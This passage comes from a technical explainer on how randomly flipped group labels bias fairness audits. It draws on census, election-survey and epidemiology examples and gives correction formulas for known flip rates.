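When the groups are the same size, ordinary clerical error could hide a true ratio of 0.75 but would be unlikely to hide one of 0.50. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, a flip rate of 4% is enough to hide total exclusion. If group 1 is 90% of applicants and the true ratio is 0.60, hiding the disparity takes a flip rate of 14.4%. That is about half the rate needed for equal groups, but well above the 9.7% needed when group 1 is 10% of applicants.

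Because symmetric random flips only move the ratio toward one, they cannot make a system that truly passes fail, apart from chance variation.

### Ratios within a subset

True-positive rates are the positive rates among qualified people, so an auditor who compares them has to recalculate the contamination shares using group 1's share of qualified people. That share can differ greatly from group 1's share of all applicants.

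Lamy and colleagues derive the new shares in proving their Lemma 1. If q1 and q0 are the fractions of groups 1 and 0 who are qualified, the share for recorded group 1 is:

α′ = αq0 / [(1 − α)q1 + αq0]

If the flips are symmetric and unrelated to qualification, this equals the original formula for α with group 1's share of qualified people in place of π.

Suppose that 10% of the employer's group 1 and 30% of group 0 hold a particular certificate, which makes 100 and 2,700 people. To isolate the effect of group size, let the acceptance rates among certificate holders be the same as overall, 0.30 and 0.50. The true ratio among them is therefore still 0.60, but group 1's share has dropped from 10% to 3.6%. At f = 0.10 the expected counts are:

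| Recorded label | Certificate holders from group 1 | Certificate holders from group 0 | Accepted | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 270 | 162 of 360 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 10 | 2,430 | 1,218 of 2,440 | 0.499 |

Among certificate holders, the recorded ratio is 0.90, compared with 0.80 among all applicants. Three quarters of those with label 1 belong to group 0, and a flip rate of 3.6% would have raised the ratio to the four-fifths threshold.

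The bias can also be smaller within a subset of applicants. If group 1 makes up half of the applicants to one department and the true ratio there is 0.60, flipping the same 10% of labels gives a recorded ratio of 0.667. Differences between departments' recorded ratios may therefore partly reflect the mix of groups that applied to each one.

### Married couples in the US census

Even a low error rate can badly contaminate a rare group, as happened in the 2000 US census. Some people marked the wrong box for their own or their spouse's sex. In 1990, the Census Bureau had treated a same-sex "husband/wife" as a contradiction and usually changed the recorded sex. In 2000, hoping to count same-sex couples better, it kept the recorded sex and changed the relationship to "unmarried partner". A different-sex married couple with one wrong sex entry could therefore be counted as a same-sex couple.

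Black, Gates and colleagues (2007), in *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census*, estimated the damage from a public sample of 5% of households. About half of the recorded same-sex couples in it had a marital status that the Bureau had overwritten, in most cases because the form had said they were married. The researchers used children as a marker, since far more married couples than same-sex couples had children at home. Among recorded male couples with an overwritten status, 40.9% had children. Given these people's ages, education and ethnicity, the researchers predicted 47.1% if all of them were really different-sex married couples and 10.9% if all were male couples. A mixture of 83% and 17% reproduces the observed figure:

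0.829 × 0.471 + 0.171 × 0.109 = 0.409

The same calculation for women gave a different-sex share of 90%. About 43% of all recorded male couples and 47% of all recorded female couples were probably different-sex, including couples whose status the Bureau had not changed. The method assumes that people with and without children are equally likely to misreport sex, which Black and colleagues could not test. However, a separate calculation from known rates of sex miscoding, about 20 per 10,000 people, gave similar estimates of 42% and 41%.

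The wrong entries pulled the small group's measured rate toward the large group's, as the mixture formula predicts. In the census sample, 23.2% of all recorded male couples had children, compared with 8.3% of those whose marital status the Bureau had not overwritten. Dividing by the 47.1% rate for married couples gives ratios of 0.49 for the first group and 0.18 for the second. The second group is an imperfect standard because it leaves out male couples who described themselves as married. But a survey whose interviewers double-checked the sex of same-sex spouses found a similar rate, with children in 9.4% of its 108 male couples.

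The problem returned in 2010, when the Bureau counted same-sex spouses and unmarried partners separately. O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, checked the recorded sex against first names. They counted an entry as an error if at least 95% of the people with that name in the same state were of the other sex. Their results allow a direct comparison between a very rare group and a less rare one:

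| | Married | Unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Different-sex couples | 56.5 million | 6.8 million |
| Recorded same-sex couples | 349,377 | 552,620 |
| Same-sex couples after correction | 131,729 | 514,735 |
| Wrong entries among recorded same-sex couples | 62% | 7% |
| Wrong entries per 1,000 different-sex couples | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Different-sex married couples made fewer errors per thousand than different-sex unmarried couples, yet the share of recorded same-sex couples who were actually different-sex was nine times as high among married couples as among unmarried ones. After correction, same-sex couples made up about 0.2% of married couples and 7% of unmarried couples. The error rate was therefore higher than the same-sex share among married couples, but far below it among unmarried couples.

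The errors also distorted the geographic pattern. States from Georgia to New Mexico all went from above-average to below-average proportions of same-sex spousal households after the correction. These states had relied heavily on the paper form that interviewers used to follow up households that did not reply by post. That form produced about 10 false same-sex couples per 1,000 different-sex couples, compared with about 3 for the postal form.

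The name check probably missed some errors. Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records*, compared the 2010 census with Social Security records instead of checking names. Of the 306,587 recorded same-sex married couples they could match, 73% were different-sex according to those records. Some matches may have linked the wrong people, but the figure for unmarried same-sex couples was again only 7%.

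The Bureau's yearly household survey gives some idea of how much a better form can help. In 2008 the Bureau redesigned the questionnaire, placing the boxes for male and female side by side instead of one above the other. It had also stopped automatically recording "male" when someone ticked both. O'Connell, Lofquist and colleagues (2010), in *New Estimates of Same-Sex Couple Households from the American Community Survey*, report that the estimated number of same-sex spouses fell from 340,848 in 2007 to 149,956 in 2008, while the number of same-sex unmarried partners hardly changed, from 412,770 to 414,787. Part of the fall came from a new rule for classifying couples with missing answers. Kreider and Lofquist found that, even with the new form, 57% of the same-sex married couples recorded in the 2010 survey were different-sex in Social Security records.

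### Noncitizens in an election survey

Much less contamination can matter if the question is whether a rate is zero. In 2014 three political scientists used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, to conclude that a small percentage of noncitizens vote. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* (2015) that citizens who had ticked the wrong citizenship box could account for the whole result.

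Their example has 19,500 citizens and 500 noncitizens among its 20,000 respondents. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 19 citizens are recorded as noncitizens, bringing that group to 519. If 70% of citizens vote and no noncitizens do, about 13 of the 519 will be voters. The recorded voting rate is then 2.5%, although the true rate is zero. (The paper gives 2.8%, a small division error.) Only 3.7% of the recorded noncitizens are mislabeled (α = 0.037).

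Ansolabehere and colleagues examined about 19,000 people who had answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012. Of those who called themselves citizens in 2010, 99.9% did so again in 2012. Another 85 people called themselves noncitizens both times, and voter records showed that none had voted in 2010. Of the 20 who switched from citizen to noncitizen, three had voted. The researchers concluded that the rate of noncitizen voting was likely zero.

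The original researchers' rebuttal, *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample* (Richman, Earnest and Chattha, 2017), points out that 85 people are too few to rule out a low rate. If 1.3% of noncitizens had voted, as the full 2010 survey implied, the chance of finding no voters among 85 would still be 32%.

Richman and colleagues' more important objection is to the 2015 argument's assumption that citizens and noncitizens are equally likely to tick the wrong box, which the symmetric flip model also makes. If that were true, nearly everyone who gave inconsistent answers would be a citizen, and about 68% of them should have voted. Only 7.1% had. Richman and colleagues argue that many of these respondents were noncitizens who had at some point claimed to be citizens. If so, fewer citizens were misrecorded as noncitizens than the 2015 calculation supposed.

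They also compared political attitudes in the 2012 survey. Among recorded noncitizens, 69% of those who had voted and 65% of those who had not supported legal status for working, taxpaying illegal immigrants, compared with 46% of citizens. This suggests that the recorded noncitizens who voted were not simply a random sample of mislabeled citizens. But there were only 32 of these voters, and support was 59% among naturalized citizens, who may be more likely than other citizens to tick the wrong box. The 2015 calculation shows that an error rate of one in a thousand could produce the apparent voting rate, but turnout was low among people with inconsistent answers, so it is doubtful that such errors explain all of it.

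## Sample size, sampling error and statistical power

With a tenth of the labels flipped, the employer's recorded ratio centres on about 0.80 whether the file holds 200 applicants or 10,000. The gap between 0.80 and the true ratio of 0.60 is bias, which depends on the flip rate and the group share and does not shrink with more data. Sampling error is the scatter of individual audit results around their centre, and it shrinks as the number of people grows. Even a file containing every applicant has sampling error if the auditor wants to judge the decision process, because a different set of people could have applied.

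### Intervals around the wrong number

Statisticians usually measure the sampling error of a ratio on the logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are steps of equal size. If p1 and p0 are the positive rates of the two recorded groups, and a1 and a0 are the numbers of people accepted in each, then:

standard error of log ratio = √[(1 − p1)/a1 + (1 − p0)/a0]

For the 10,000 applicants with f = 0.10, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.60/720 + 0.502/4,080) = 0.031. With 200 applicants in the same proportions, the expected numbers accepted are 14.4 and 81.6, and the standard error is 0.219. To get a 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies the ratio by e raised to 1.96 times the standard error. That factor is 1.54 for 200 applicants and 1.06 for 10,000.

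The table shows the interval for an audit that lands exactly on 0.804, and the approximate chance that an audit's interval contains the true ratio:

| Applicants | 95% interval around 0.804 | Chance of containing 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.52 to 1.23 | 70% |
| 500 | 0.61 to 1.05 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.97 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.85 | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.79 to 0.82 | practically zero |

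The small audit's interval is wide enough to include the true ratio most of the time. The audit of 10,000 people gives a precise but wrong estimate, and its narrow interval does not reveal the error. These intervals account only for sampling error, so "95%" describes how often they would contain the value that the recorded ratio approaches as the sample grows.

Flipped labels make the intervals narrower than correct labels would. With 200 applicants and correct labels, the interval around 0.60 is wide, from 0.30 to 1.19, because only 20 people belong to group 1. After the flips, about 36 people carry the group 1 label, which makes the group's measured rate less variable but also less accurate.

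Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, separated sampling error from bias in a simulated audit of a medical algorithm. They gave each person an estimated probability of belonging to a group, drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people from a population of 50,000, and measured the algorithm's false negative rate. Larger samples reduced the sampling error but not the bias. Sampling error was larger than bias in most of their scenarios, and they expected the same for very small groups.

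That expectation does not hold for random flips. The experiment simulated two groups of nearly equal size and used group probabilities that were close to perfectly accurate. In the running example, the bias on the log scale exceeds one standard error once the audit has about 110 applicants. For a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 applicants, with the same true ratio and flip rate, the bias is 14 times the standard error.

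### A single audit can land on either side

Symmetric flips move the centre of the distribution of ratios across many hypothetical audits toward one, but individual audits can differ. Among audits of 200 applicants with f = 0.10, about 12% would give a ratio below 0.60, exaggerating the disparity, and about 14% would give a ratio above one, suggesting that group 1 is favoured.

Epidemiologists have had to correct the same misreading in their own field. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated cohorts of 10,000 people, with 10,000 repetitions for each combination of risks and error rates. One set of cohorts had 1,000 exposed and 9,000 unexposed people, the same split as the employer's applicants. These are some of its results when 20% of each group had the wrong exposure label:

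| True risk ratio | Risk if unexposed | Average recorded ratio | Below one | Between one and the truth | Above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 1.13 | 28% | 62% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.14 | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.26 | 13% | 86% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.27 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.77 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All these true ratios are above one, so "below one" means that the estimate was in the wrong direction. The averages match the mixture formula, which gives 1.27 for a true ratio of 2. In the first row, more than a third of the estimates fell outside the range between one and the true ratio, even though each study included 10,000 people. Only about 15 of the 1,000 exposed people got the disease, and the standard error depends mainly on case counts like this one. An auditor of a very selective employer has the same problem, because a large file may contain only a handful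 of acceptances from group 1.

Groups of equal size produced more overestimates because the bias was weaker. With 5,000 people in each group, a true ratio of 1.5 and a 1% baseline risk, 19% of studies overestimated the ratio. Jurek and colleagues advise researchers not to infer that their own result is an underestimate unless its confidence interval is very narrow. With a wider interval, researchers can say only that an underestimate is more likely than an overestimate.

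The label flips are also a source of chance error. Even if everyone has the same probability of a wrong label, a particular file may contain wrong labels for a larger share of the refused than of the accepted. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don’t Always Go as Expected*, illustrate this with 1,000 exposed people, of whom 100 fall ill, and 1,000 unexposed people, of whom 50 do. The true risk ratio is 2. Each exposed person has a 10% chance of being listed as unexposed, and every unexposed person is labelled correctly. If exactly 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy exposed people keep the right label, the recorded ratio is 1.83. If 92% of the ill and 87% of the healthy happen to keep it, the ratio is 2.04.

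It would be unusual for only 87% of 900 healthy people to keep their labels, because that is three standard deviations below the expected 90%. But the recorded ratio is also 2.04 if 94 of the 100 ill people and 90% of the healthy people keep their labels. The probability that at least 94 ill people keep their labels is about 12%.

Whitcomb and Naimi then simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people for each of 25 combinations of error rates, with 10% of people exposed. When 5% of exposed people lost their label and no unexposed person gained it, the estimate was further from one than correct labels would have given in 46% of studies. These errors affected only the small exposed group, so the bias was tiny and the direction of the change was due to chance. The 46% figure is therefore a poor guide to symmetric flips. With 5% errors in both groups, the share fell to 3%, and with 20% errors in both,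 it was zero.

### Chance gaps and the worst-looking group

Sampling error can make a disparity look larger or smaller, but some common ways of reporting the ratio systematically exaggerate the disparity. If an auditor always divides the lower rate by the higher one, the result can never exceed one. Two groups with identical true rates will nearly always differ a little in the data, so their average reported ratio is below one.

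The exaggeration grows when the auditor compares many groups and reports the largest disparity. Suppose five groups of 50 people each have a true acceptance rate of 0.50, so the true ratio between any two groups is 1. The highest and lowest of the five measured rates will be about 0.58 and 0.42 on average, for a ratio of 0.72. With ten such groups, the ratio drops to about 0.64. With five groups of 500, the ratio is about 0.90.

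Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six measures that summarize differences between groups, including the ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest's. They divided about 5,000 simulated people into between five and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and did so more as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A model could therefore appear less fair by language than by age only because the data contain more languages than age bands.

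Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, did not fix this. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the nominal 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the sampling variance, including the extra variance that resampling adds, raised coverage to over 99%. On census income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a classifier's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

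Small samples can exaggerate a disparity, while randomly flipped labels shrink it. An auditor can't count on these errors to cancel, because a larger sample reduces the exaggeration but not the shrinkage. A small audit may therefore overstate a disparity that a large audit of the same process, with the same faulty labels, understates.

An auditor with restricted access to data may not be able to choose the sample size. In *Access Denied* (2025), cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of fairness measurements that fell inside the full sample's 95% interval from 100% to 68% on average. When the true disparity was low, the smaller samples could indicate bias against the wrong group.

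### The four-fifths threshold in small samples

An early paper on the four-fifths threshold, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, presented a model for calculating the exact probability that the threshold will indicate a disparity when none exists, and the exact probability that it will miss a real one.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that screen applicants in two stages. In their first experiment, minority and majority scores came from identical distributions, so every ratio below 0.8 was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, false alarms occurred 10% to 35% of the time when the selection rates were 0.30 or 0.10. Also requiring a statistically significant difference made false alarms much rarer. In a second experiment with realistic score differences,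 the ratio fell below 0.8 in about 75% of cases when an employer used a cognitive test followed by a structured interview.

Label flips change both error rates. The table shows the approximate chance that a single audit of the running example gives a ratio below 0.8. In the parity columns, both groups have an acceptance rate of 0.50.

| Applicants | Parity, correct labels | Parity, f = 0.10 | True ratio 0.60, correct labels | True ratio 0.60, f = 0.10 |
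|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19% | 13% | 82% | 49% |
| 2,000 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31% |

With 200 applicants, flipped labels slightly reduce false alarms because they enlarge recorded group 1 and make its measured rate less variable. They also reduce the chance of detecting the real disparity from 82% to 49%. A larger sample would make detection almost certain if the labels were correct. With flipped labels, it makes the employer more likely to pass, because the recorded ratio converges to 0.804, just above the threshold. With a million applicants, the chance of a warning would be about 6%.

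### How much power the flips cost

A significance test checks only whether the two groups' rates differ. Symmetric flips do not change its false-alarm rate, because groups with equal rates still have equal rates after the flips. The flips do reduce the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

Suppose the true gap in positive rates is d, and it is small enough that both groups have a rate close to p. In a sample of n people with correct labels, the variance of the measured gap is p(1 − p)/[nπ(1 − π)]. Power depends on the squared gap divided by this variance:

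signal with correct labels = nπ(1 − π)d² / [p(1 − p)]

With flipped labels, write s for the recorded share of group 1. The gap shrinks to (1 − α − β)d, and s replaces π in the variance:

signal with flipped labels = ns(1 − s)(1 − α − β)²d² / [p(1 − p)]

Since 1 − α − β equals (1 − 2f)π(1 − π)/[s(1 − s)], dividing the second signal by the first leaves:

φ² = (1 − 2f)²π(1 − π) / [s(1 − s)]

The quantity φ is the correlation between true group and recorded label, each coded as zero or one. It equals one when every label is right and zero when labels are coin tosses. To restore the original power, the auditor needs 1/φ² times as many people:

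| Group share π | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 | f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 5.94 |
| 1% | 2.04 | 6.92 | 15.2 | 45.9 |

For example, an employer might accept 50% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, with group 1 making up a tenth of the applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 8,700 people if the labels are correct and about 22,300 if 10% of them are randomly flipped (f = 0.10). If the groups were equal in size, the same flip rate would raise the required sample from about 3,100 to 4,900.

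Correcting for the flips does not restore the lost power. It moves the estimated ratio away from one but widens its interval, and Baum and colleagues point out that random error remains after the adjustment. *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty* (Greenland and Gustafson, 2006) addresses the related question of whether allowing for such errors makes an analyst more certain that an observed association has the right sign.

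### Small groups that look large enough

Auditors often leave out groups that are too small to measure. For example, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) omits six combinations of race and age with fewer than eight people from part of its analysis of the COMPAS recidivism data. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

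Flipped labels can make a minimum group size rule fail without anyone noticing. If a fraction f of labels are flipped and a group's true share is π, its expected recorded share is f + (1 − 2f)π, which never falls below f. If 5% of labels are wrong, a rule that excludes groups under 2% of the file will, on average, exclude no group, however rare it really is. Among 200 applicants with f = 0.10, a group with two real members will have about 22 recorded ones, enough to pass a minimum of eight.

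An auditor cannot detect the bias from the standard error, which can shrink when labels are flipped. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 10,000 applicants. With correct labels, the group has 100 people and the standard error of the log ratio is 0.153. With a flip rate of f = 0.10, the recorded group has 1,080 people and the standard error falls to 0.033. The auditor would then report a ratio of 0.97 with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.03, when the true ratio is 0.60.

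### Tests with a tolerance

A test of exact parity is poorly suited to compliance audits because it flags trivial gaps in large datasets and misses serious ones in small datasets. Some recent methods instead test against a permitted level of disparity, though they differ in which side bears the burden of proof.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the company by adapting equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to establish that two products have similar effects. The null hypothesis is that the disparity is at or beyond the tolerance, and the company passes only if the test rejects it. For a ratio with a tolerance of 0.80, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25, or within 0.223 of zero on the log scale. The company fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range, and there is insufficient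 information to decide if the interval crosses either limit. If the labels are correct, a system whose true ratio is 0.80 or lower has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

Random flips break that guarantee. At f = 0.10, the running example would usually get a verdict of insufficient information, because its 90% interval of 0.76 to 0.85 includes 0.80. At f = 0.15, an employer with a true ratio of 0.60 has a recorded ratio of 0.852 and about a 27% chance of passing with 2,000 applicants, 74% with 10,000 and more than 99% with 50,000. Huang and Hooker count it as an advantage of equivalence testing that large samples make it easier for a fair system to pass, but when labels are flipped, large samples can also make it easier for an unfair system to pass.

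Planning the sample size from a pilot study would make the problem worse. The sample-size formula divides the variance of the estimate by the square of its distance from the tolerance. With recorded data at a flip rate of f = 0.15, it would recommend about 11,700 applicants for an 80% chance of certifying this employer as fair. An auditor who knew the flip rate could correct for it by narrowing the tolerance band, similar to how Lamy and colleagues tightened the limit for the difference in rates. A true ratio of 0.80 appears as 0.926 at f = 0.15, so the lower limit would have to be 0.926.

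Huang and Hooker tried their method on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. All 34 failed, with drivers in mostly non-white zip codes paying $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes of comparable risk. Huang and Hooker used zip code as a proxy for each driver's race, and they present the result as an illustration, not a definitive audit. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found that inferred race can either shrink or amplify an estimated disparity compared with self-reported race, so a fail based on such a proxy may be wrong. The audit protocol calls for auditors to record the inference method and its expected accuracy, but does not adjust the tolerance for them.

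Other methods presume the company is fair unless the data show a disparity. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a certificate of fairness whenever the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. This certificate is easiest to get when data are scarce. For the employer with 200 applicants, an ordinary 5% test would miss the disparity about 55% of the time with correct labels and 81% of the time with f = 0.10. Huang and Hooker reject such methods in general, because failing to find a violation is no evidence of compliance.

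The test in the later tolerance-based paper by three members of that group assumes the disparity is acceptable and certifies a violation only on strong evidence against that assumption. Theorem 2 shows that, as the sample grows, the probability of a false accusation tends to the chosen level, say 5%, if the disparity equals the tolerance, and to zero if it is smaller. Symmetric flips don't weaken this protection, because they only shrink the measured gap.

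With correct labels, the probability of certifying any fixed violation tends to one as the sample grows. This guarantee fails when labels are randomly flipped. Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points and an employer's true gap is 20 points. At a flip rate of f = 0.10, the recorded gap is 9.8 points, just inside the tolerance. With 10,000 applicants, the chance of certifying the violation drops from nearly 100% to about 3%, and it falls toward zero as the number of applicants grows.

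Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive screening tests for early warnings, which produce more false alerts near the tolerance but miss fewer violations. However, as the file grows, the alert rate for any recorded gap inside the tolerance approaches the ordinary 5%. In a large enough file, the employer's 20-point gap would therefore trigger an alert no more often than an acceptable gap.

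## Recovering the true ratio when the flip rate is known

An auditor who knows the flip rate can undo the bias by subtraction. For the employer with 10,000 applicants and f = 0.10, this recovers the true ratio of 0.60 from the recorded counts. The calculation estimates how many people of each kind are in the file, which is all an auditor needs for a ratio, but it can't identify which labels are wrong.

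Auditors know the exact value of f when the data holder randomizes the labels on purpose. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn randomizes members' self-reported race with fixed probabilities before using it to check its ranking systems. The arithmetic is the same for accidental errors, because methods for randomized response also apply to other misclassification with known probabilities, such as the errors of a medical test (van den Hout and van der Heijden).

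### Subtracting the random labels

Flipping a tenth of the labels has the same effect as keeping 80% of them and replacing the other 20% with fair coin tosses, because half the tosses give the right label anyway. The tosses put a random tenth of all applicants into each recorded group, which means 1,000 people and 480 acceptances. The other 800 people in recorded group 1 are a random sample of true group 1, and they account for the remaining 240 acceptances. This gives the correction:

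corrected positive rate = (recorded positives − f × all positives) / (recorded group size − f × all people)

group 1: (720 − 480)/(1,800 − 1,000) = 240/800 = 0.30

group 0: (4,080 − 480)/(8,200 − 1,000) = 3,600/7,200 = 0.50

The corrected ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Dividing each difference by 1 − 2f, or 0.80, also recovers the original counts, such as 300 acceptances among 1,000 people in group 1.

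If the groups have different flip rates, the auditor subtracts a different fraction from each. Recorded group 1 contains strays from group 0, so its correction uses group 0's flip rate, and the correction for recorded group 0 uses group 1's. Baum and colleagues give an equivalent formula for vaccine studies. In their Finnish example, 47 of every 100 older people were on the register as vaccinated and 16% of them caught influenza, against 20% of the other 53. The register missed a fifth of vaccinated people but listed nobody wrongly, so only the unvaccinated rate needs correcting:

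(10.60 − 0.20 × 18.12)/(53 − 0.20 × 100) = 0.211

This gives the corrected risk ratio of 0.76 mentioned earlier (0.16/0.211), and a true vaccination coverage of 59% instead of 47%.

An auditor who has only a published ratio and the sizes of the recorded groups can still correct it. The sizes and f determine the contamination shares, and rearranging the formula for the recorded ratio gives:

R = [recorded ratio × (1 − β) − α] / [1 − α − β × recorded ratio]

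For the employer, this is (0.794 − 0.50)/(0.50 − 0.010) = 0.60.

### Inverting a matrix

The correction also solves two equations with two unknowns. The flips turn the true acceptances, 300 and 4,500, into the recorded ones:

720 = 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 4,500

4,080 = 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 4,500

The multipliers form a 2×2 matrix with the rows (1 − f, f) and (f, 1 − f). Its inverse has the rows (1 − f, −f) and (−f, 1 − f), all divided by the determinant, 1 − 2f. Applying the inverse to the recorded acceptances gives:

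true acceptances, group 1 = (0.9 × 720 − 0.1 × 4,080)/0.8 = 300

true acceptances, group 0 = (0.9 × 4,080 − 0.1 × 720)/0.8 = 4,500

Applying the inverse matrix to the recorded group sizes gives 1,000 and 9,000. Epidemiologists call this the matrix method and trace it to a 1977 paper by Barron, according to Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*. The inverse does not exist at f = 0.50, where the determinant is zero. With more than two groups, *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) gives a sufficient condition for an inverse: members of every group get the right label more than half the time.

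The inputs must be counts, or fractions of all applicants, not positive rates within the recorded groups. De Smedt and colleagues published a correction formula that mistakenly uses these rates, because their formulas for the recorded risks omit the denominators. For the employer's recorded rates of 0.40 and 0.498, it gives a "corrected" ratio of 6.8.

A variant that Marshall proposed in 1990 avoids the inversion by using the share of people with each label who truly belong to group 1. Among accepted applicants, that share is 37.5% for label 1 and 0.74% for label 0, and 0.375 × 720 + 0.0074 × 4,080 is again about 300. Nouri and colleagues found this variant more precise than the matrix method in all their simulations. However, the shares depend on the mix of groups among the people accepted, so an auditor can't use shares measured at another employer, although a flip rate is easier to reuse.

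### Any number of groups

Mozannar and colleagues extended the correction to any number of groups, K. A label is right with probability 1 − f, and each of the other K − 1 labels appears with probability f/(K − 1). Their estimator uses positive rates instead of counts, so it has to undo the averaging that mixed the rates. Those averages are weighted by the contamination shares, which depend on the true group sizes. The auditor can't see those sizes, so the estimator must recover them first.

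For the employer, the recorded share of group 1 is 0.18, so its true share is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.10. Bayes' rule then gives α = 0.50 and β = 0.012. Inverting the matrix of weights recovers the rates:

r1 = [(1 − β) × 0.40 − α × 0.498] / (1 − α − β) = 0.30

r0 = [(1 − α) × 0.498 − β × 0.40] / (1 − α − β) = 0.50

The count formula gives the same answer because its denominator already corrects the group's size. With K groups, the auditor subtracts f/(K − 1), rather than f, of all positives and of all people. For three groups and f = 0.10, that is 5%. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) gives the two-answer version of this count correction and describes it as unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. A ratio of corrected counts still has some bias, which shrinks as the file grows.

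To compare positive rates among qualified people, the auditor repeats every step using only those people. In the earlier example, 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 are qualified, so 900 qualified people are recorded in group 1 and 4,900 in group 0. The corrected number in group 1 is (900 − 580)/0.80 = 400, or 6.9% of the qualified. Using group 1's 10% share of all applicants instead would give the wrong contamination shares.

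### How large the error can be

Mozannar and colleagues' Lemma 1 limits the estimator's error for differences in positive rates among people with the same qualification status. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such estimate satisfies:

|estimated gap − true gap| ≤ √[log(16/δ)/(2n)] × 4C²/m²

Here n is the number of people in the file, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, such as 0.05, and log is the natural logarithm. m is the fraction of the population in the smallest combination of group and qualification. C measures the damage from the flips. With two groups it equals (1 − f)/(1 − 2f), which is 1 for perfect labels, 1.125 at f = 0.10 and 3 at f = 0.40. The lemma holds only if the file has at least 8 log(8K/δ)/m people.

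For the employer, m is 0.04, because 400 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified members of group 1. The bound at δ = 0.05 is then about 54, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 5 percentage points would take about 11.5 billion applicants. The lemma covers every possible population and its proof uses loose inequalities, so the bound is far larger than the likely error. The lemma still proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so enough data can make it as small as needed.

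The version in the paper's appendix has an additional factor of K, which comes from a step that removes impossible estimates. In this step, Mozannar and colleagues move the groups' positive rates to the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to one. But positive rates, unlike group shares, need not add up to one. The step would change the employer's rates from 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.40 and 0.60, which would keep the difference at 0.20 but raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.67. They note that an auditor who wants only differences can skip this step. An auditor who wants a ratio should also skip it, and instead limit each rate separately to the range from zero to one.

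### The price in variance

Subtraction removes the bias but makes the random error larger relative to the estimate. The 720 recorded acceptances in group 1 have a standard error of about 26, or 4%. Subtracting 480 leaves 240 acceptances with an error of similar size, or about 10%.

The delta method turns errors like these into a standard error for the ratio. It measures how far the logarithm of the ratio moves when one input changes slightly, then adds up the squared movements. Let v be the variance of the log ratio with correct labels, and let u be the sum of one over each true group size:

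v = 1/300 − 1/1,000 + 1/4,500 − 1/9,000 = 0.00244

u = 1/1,000 + 1/9,000 = 0.00111

Changing one accepted person's label from 0 to 1 raises the corrected log ratio by v/(1 − 2f). The same change for a refused person lowers it by u/(1 − 2f). Each label is a biased coin toss with variance f(1 − f). If A people are accepted and B refused, the total is:

variance of corrected log ratio = v + [f(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)²] × (Av² + Bu²)

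For the employer, this is 0.00244 + 0.00494 = 0.00738, so the flips account for two thirds of the variance. The standard error is 0.086, and the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.71. This table gives the interval for an estimate that lands exactly on 0.60:

| Applicants | Correct labels | Corrected for f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 to 1.19 | 0.18 to 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 to 0.82 | 0.35 to 1.02 |
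| 10,000 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

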